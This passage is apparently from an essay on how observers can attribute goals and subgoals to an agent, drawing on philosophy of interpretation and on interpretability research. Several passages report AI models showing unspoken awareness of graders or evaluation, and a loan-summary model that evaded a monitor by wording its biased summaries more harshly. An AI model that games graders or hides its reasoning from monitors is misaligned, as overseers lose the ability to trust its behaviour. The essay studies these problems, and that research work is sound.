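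Signals inside the model can reveal some of this unspoken reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 reports on two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. An observer could also suppress a model's representation of being tested and check whether its choices change. If they didn't, its behaviour in the test would be better evidence of its priorities elsewhere.

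## What a fitted goal hierarchy can be said to show

Suppose two goal hierarchies both fit everything an agent has done and predict its behaviour in new situations equally well, and nothing the agent could ever do would favour one over the other. Philosophers disagree about whether one of them could still be the right one.

### Two reasons for fetching a key

Suppose the agent in the corridor is a caretaker who fetches a key and opens a locked door. The obvious attribution, *door-first*, is that she wants to get through the door and fetches the key to do so. The rival, *key-first*, comes from potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.9, giving the key a potential of 10 moves the reward from opening the door to picking up the key.

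| What she does | Door-first | Key-first |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 0 | 9 |
| Holds it for a step | 0 | −1 |
| Puts it down | 0 | −10 |
| Opens the door with it | 10 | 0 |
| Walks through an open door without it | 10 | 10 |

If the key-first attribution is right, she loves getting the key, finds it a nuisance to carry, hates putting it down, and opens the door to end the nuisance. Her whole plan is worth 9 under either attribution.

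Removing the door would not show whether the key is only a means in this case, although it is usually a good test. A door-first caretaker would have no reason to fetch the key, and neither would a key-first one, because the nuisance of holding the key for ever would exactly cancel the pleasure of picking it up.

With these particular numbers, a deadline or a change in her patience could distinguish the two attributions, but a defender of key-first could adjust the numbers to match. So let's assume the two attributions agree on everything she would ever do, including what she would say if asked why she wanted the key.

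### Davidson and charity

Donald Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) is about *radical interpretation*, the task of working out from scratch what someone believes and what their words mean. The interpreter has to infer both at once, because what people say depends on both. Decision theory has a similar problem, since someone's choice between two bets depends on what they want and on how likely they think each outcome is. Davidson starts from a *principle of charity*, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent, mostly right about the world and mostly in favour of good things, all by the interpreter's own standards.

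The principle of charity favours door-first. If the caretaker says she is fetching the key to open the door, an interpreter who accepts door-first can take her at her word, while one who prefers key-first has to suppose that she is lying, doesn't know her own reasons, or means something unusual by her words.

Davidson thought that some of the remaining indeterminacy was harmless. He points out that if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options, so do −17, −2 and 13. Both lists are evenly spaced, so choosing between them is like choosing units.

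Door-first and key-first are only partly like this. They assign the same value to each complete course of action open to the caretaker, so someone who thinks that wanting consists only in comparing complete courses of action will see no real disagreement. But they differ in which moments they count as good for her. If the numbers measured how she felt, key-first would mean that she disliked every moment of carrying the key, which would matter to anyone who cared about her.

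### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more evidence. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how his inner states cause one another, and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis isn't proposing a practical method. He wants to know how the physical facts settle the mental ones, and he suggests six constraints, two of which bear most directly on desires:

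- **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Roughly, his action should have the highest expected utility of those open to him.
- **Charity.** Some shared set of basic values should lead approximately to our desires, given our beliefs, and approximately to Karl's, given his.

Under Lewis's version of charity, Karl can want different things from us if his life has given him different beliefs. His training can also have some effect on his basic values, such as whether he likes raw eel.

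Fetching the key is the best option under both door-first and key-first, so rationalization doesn't distinguish them. Door-first is the better interpretation by the principle of charity, because it is hard to think of basic values we share with the caretaker that would make her delight in picking up a key and dread putting it down. Her own explanation ought to count too. Lewis has a principle that connects people's beliefs with what they are disposed to say, but he admits he doesn't quite see how to state one for desires.

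Lewis accepts that someone's desires can be indeterminate when no interpretation satisfies every constraint and several compromises are equally good. A compulsive thief's confused desires might be an example. But he does not believe that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He calls this a credo and gives no argument for it. Even if he is right, the missing constraint might concern the agent's inner workings, which would be no help to an observer who sees only behaviour.

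Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that we should interpret an individual as a member of a kind. In one model of calculator, for example, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. A defective calculator of that model in that state is still storing the number, even if the state no longer has its usual effects. For a language model, the relevant kind might be all language models, or only the successive snapshots from one training run. Lewis recognises that an unclear choice of kind is another source of indeterminacy. He suggests that when the best interpretations conflict, we could attribute only what they agree on.

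Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, object that charity depends on the interpreter, since three interpreters with different basic desires would interpret the same person in three different ways. Lewis and Davidson hoped that decision theory would help, because Ethan Bolker had proved that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can deduce probabilities and utilities that represent them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter who relies on such theorems will face at least one of three problems. The method may allow several interpretations, it may not apply to ordinary people, or it may need information that the interpreter can't have. For instance, the interpreter is supposed to start from physical facts, but a preference for tea over coffee is already a state of mind.

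Bolker's theorem wouldn't distinguish door-first from key-first even if the caretaker's preferences satisfied the axioms. It would show how much she wanted each possible outcome in total, and those totals are the same under both.

### Dennett's patterns

An observer who takes what Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what its beliefs and goals give it reason to do. Bellot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather made food scarce. This description helps us anticipate how bears might behave as the climate changes, whatever is going on in the bear's head.

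In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that a pattern in some data is real if a description of the data that uses the pattern can be shorter than a list of every item. On this view, an agent really has goals if attributing them lets us predict a lot of its behaviour from a short description.

Door-first predicts everything the caretaker does from one fact, that getting through the door is worth 10. Key-first makes the same predictions but needs several numbers that happen to cancel out. Dennett would therefore have good reason to use door-first, but less reason to call key-first false, because he thought two attributions could differ without any deeper fact to settle which gave the person's real beliefs. Brevity is also an imperfect guide, since the degenerate planner-reward pairs are nearly as short as the shortest explanation.

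Hattiangadi and Stefánsson take Dennett to mean that we project goals onto physical systems, although he insisted that the patterns are really there. Neither reading gives us a reason to prefer the key-first hierarchy, because its added complications predict nothing.

### Goals as internal states

A realist about goals thinks they are states inside the agent that cause its behaviour. On this view, door-first and key-first differ on something a neuroscientist could in principle investigate. If key-first is right, something in the caretaker's brain registers carrying the key as a nuisance, and this gets her to open the door, whereas if door-first is right, there is no such state. In the first case, if the neuroscientist suppressed that state, the caretaker would have no reason to open the door and might leave it shut.

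The two attributions can still agree on all her behaviour, because the neuroscientist has changed the caretaker herself and not her circumstances. Lewis could use this evidence too, since his interpreter knows all the physical facts.

A realist also has to accept that both attributions could be wrong. After years in the job, the caretaker may fetch the key out of habit whenever she sees a locked door, without representing either the key or the door as something she wants. Door-first would still predict her behaviour, but it would be a poor description of why she acted.

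### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from inside the agent. On behaviour, it mainly criticises a 2024 definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues. Under that definition, a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming the agent is optimising for that goal. The standard example is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid.

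Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from the mouse's grid. Every route is then equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching. The same happens if they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero in the grid without cheese, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there.

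I don't think this does much damage to the measure.

If the goal makes no difference to what the mouse should do in a grid, the mouse's behaviour there is no evidence about that goal, so the observer needs to put the cheese back. A mouse that wants the cheese but can't reach it is a harder case. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge a possible remedy from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what an agent can do and then compare its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities.

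Their objection about detail is stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, only the protein in it, or an end to its hunger, and adding another condition always produces another candidate. An observer can test many of these, for example by swapping in mozzarella or feeding the mouse beforehand, but some will always remain. The observer should therefore describe the goal only as precisely as the tests allow.

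Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think, and the exact calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. But a goal can be real even if it is hard to calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that failing to measure something isn't evidence of its absence. They also note that people rarely reason about each other more than two or three levels deep, so a simpler model may predict real agents well enough.

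Looking inside the agent brings other problems. Two systems can have the same goal and implement it in completely different ways, so a detector that works on one may fail on the other. To demonstrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

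This result is weak evidence that goals have no detectable internal form. The criticised method reads a network's *activations*, its internal activity as it processes an input, rather than its weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections rearranges a network's weights without changing what the network does, which makes raw weights hard to compare. Sorting points into two groups also barely counts as a goal. Researchers should still check a detector on each new system before trusting it.

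There may also be no state that represents the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), which found that mice tracked their progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the mice didn't need to represent the goal itself. A realist could accept this and look for the progress signal instead, but that signal might not show which goals served which others.

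Finally, a goal may depend on things outside the agent. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. In his 1983 postscripts, Lewis wants an interpreter to describe only the part of a belief that is in the believer's head. He uses the example of Pierre, who has heard of a city called Londres and believes that it is pretty. The city is London, but if Pierre had been psychologically just the same and the name had belonged to Bristol, his belief would have been about Bristol. An observer can likewise say that the mouse is looking for something yellow, and check by offering it a yellow block.

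Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a system fits the framework used to observe it. They are right, but once an observer has specified a behaviour model and a list of goals, anyone can check how well these predict what the agent does. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study agents in realistic simulations, but they don't object to these measures if researchers make their assumptions clear and use the measures in suitable settings.

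### Evidence from inside AI systems

Researchers can examine and alter the inside of a language model much more easily than a caretaker's brain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into text. One language model describes the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. When they used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

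The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Descriptions of *why* a model did something need particular care. Both parts of the tool start as copies of the model under study, which was trained on many stories about people fetching keys to open doors. A description that mentions fetching a key to open a door may therefore reflect this general knowledge and not what caused the action. A better test would be to change the relevant activations and see whether the model still fetches the key.

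Such tools are easier to judge when somebody knows the right answer. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, one team secretly trained a model to do whatever it believed its automated graders would score highly. The model learned 52 odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four other teams tried to find the underlying cause, and three succeeded. This is encouraging evidence that investigators can sometimes find the goal behind many behaviours, even when those behaviours could easily be taken for separate tastes. But these teams had evidence beyond the model's internals, including some of its training data. On a similar task, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents using their tool could succeed without that data.

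Outside such exercises, researchers seldom know the right answer. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then made the decision. Its training rewarded bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may have chosen the harsh wording to get past the monitor, or the wording may have been a reflex with no further purpose. To test a detector of deliberate concealment on this model, a researcher would already have to know which explanation was right, which is what the detector is meant to determine.

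*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its long-standing focus on fully understanding how models work, towards research that could help with safety now or within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so observers may learn less from what it writes. Another is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on knowing what a model was thinking when it acted. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

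Internal evidence can therefore already help show that a model was considering something when it made a decision, and sometimes that this affected what it did. Working out which of its goals are subgoals of others is much closer to a full explanation, which both teams no longer treat as their main aim.

### How to report an attribution

An observer can report an inferred hierarchy without first settling what goals are. A good report does four things:

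1. It states the behaviour model and the candidate hierarchies, since the result depends on both.
2. It gives every candidate that fits, or describes what they have in common if there are too many to list. This matters most when one of them is dangerous, because readers who see only the best fit can't prepare for the others.
3. It identifies situations in which those candidates predict different behaviour, and gives the results of testing them. If the agent's beliefs are uncertain, the prediction may only be a range.
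4. It claims no more structure than the successful predictions need. If only charity or simplicity favours one hierarchy, it says so.

It would be fair to report that the caretaker fetches the key when it will get her through the door. Door-first is the simplest explanation and matches her own explanation, but her behaviour can't rule out key-first.

The maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues, in which a language-model agent sometimes picked up a useless key, provide a more realistic example. This report meets the standard:

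> We assumed that the agent usually moves towards what it wants, and considered whether it fetched the key to reach the goal square, for its own sake, or both. It fetched the key in every trial with a locked door but in only 17% of those without one, so we conclude that it fetched the key mainly to reach the square. We can't yet say whether the 17% reflects a weak liking for keys, a habit or a misreading of the prompt.

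This one does not:

> The agent has an intrinsic drive to collect keys, which competes with its goal of reaching the exit. It showed this drive by picking up keys it had no use for.

The second report could be true, but it doesn't mention a behaviour model or any explanation other than a liking for keys.
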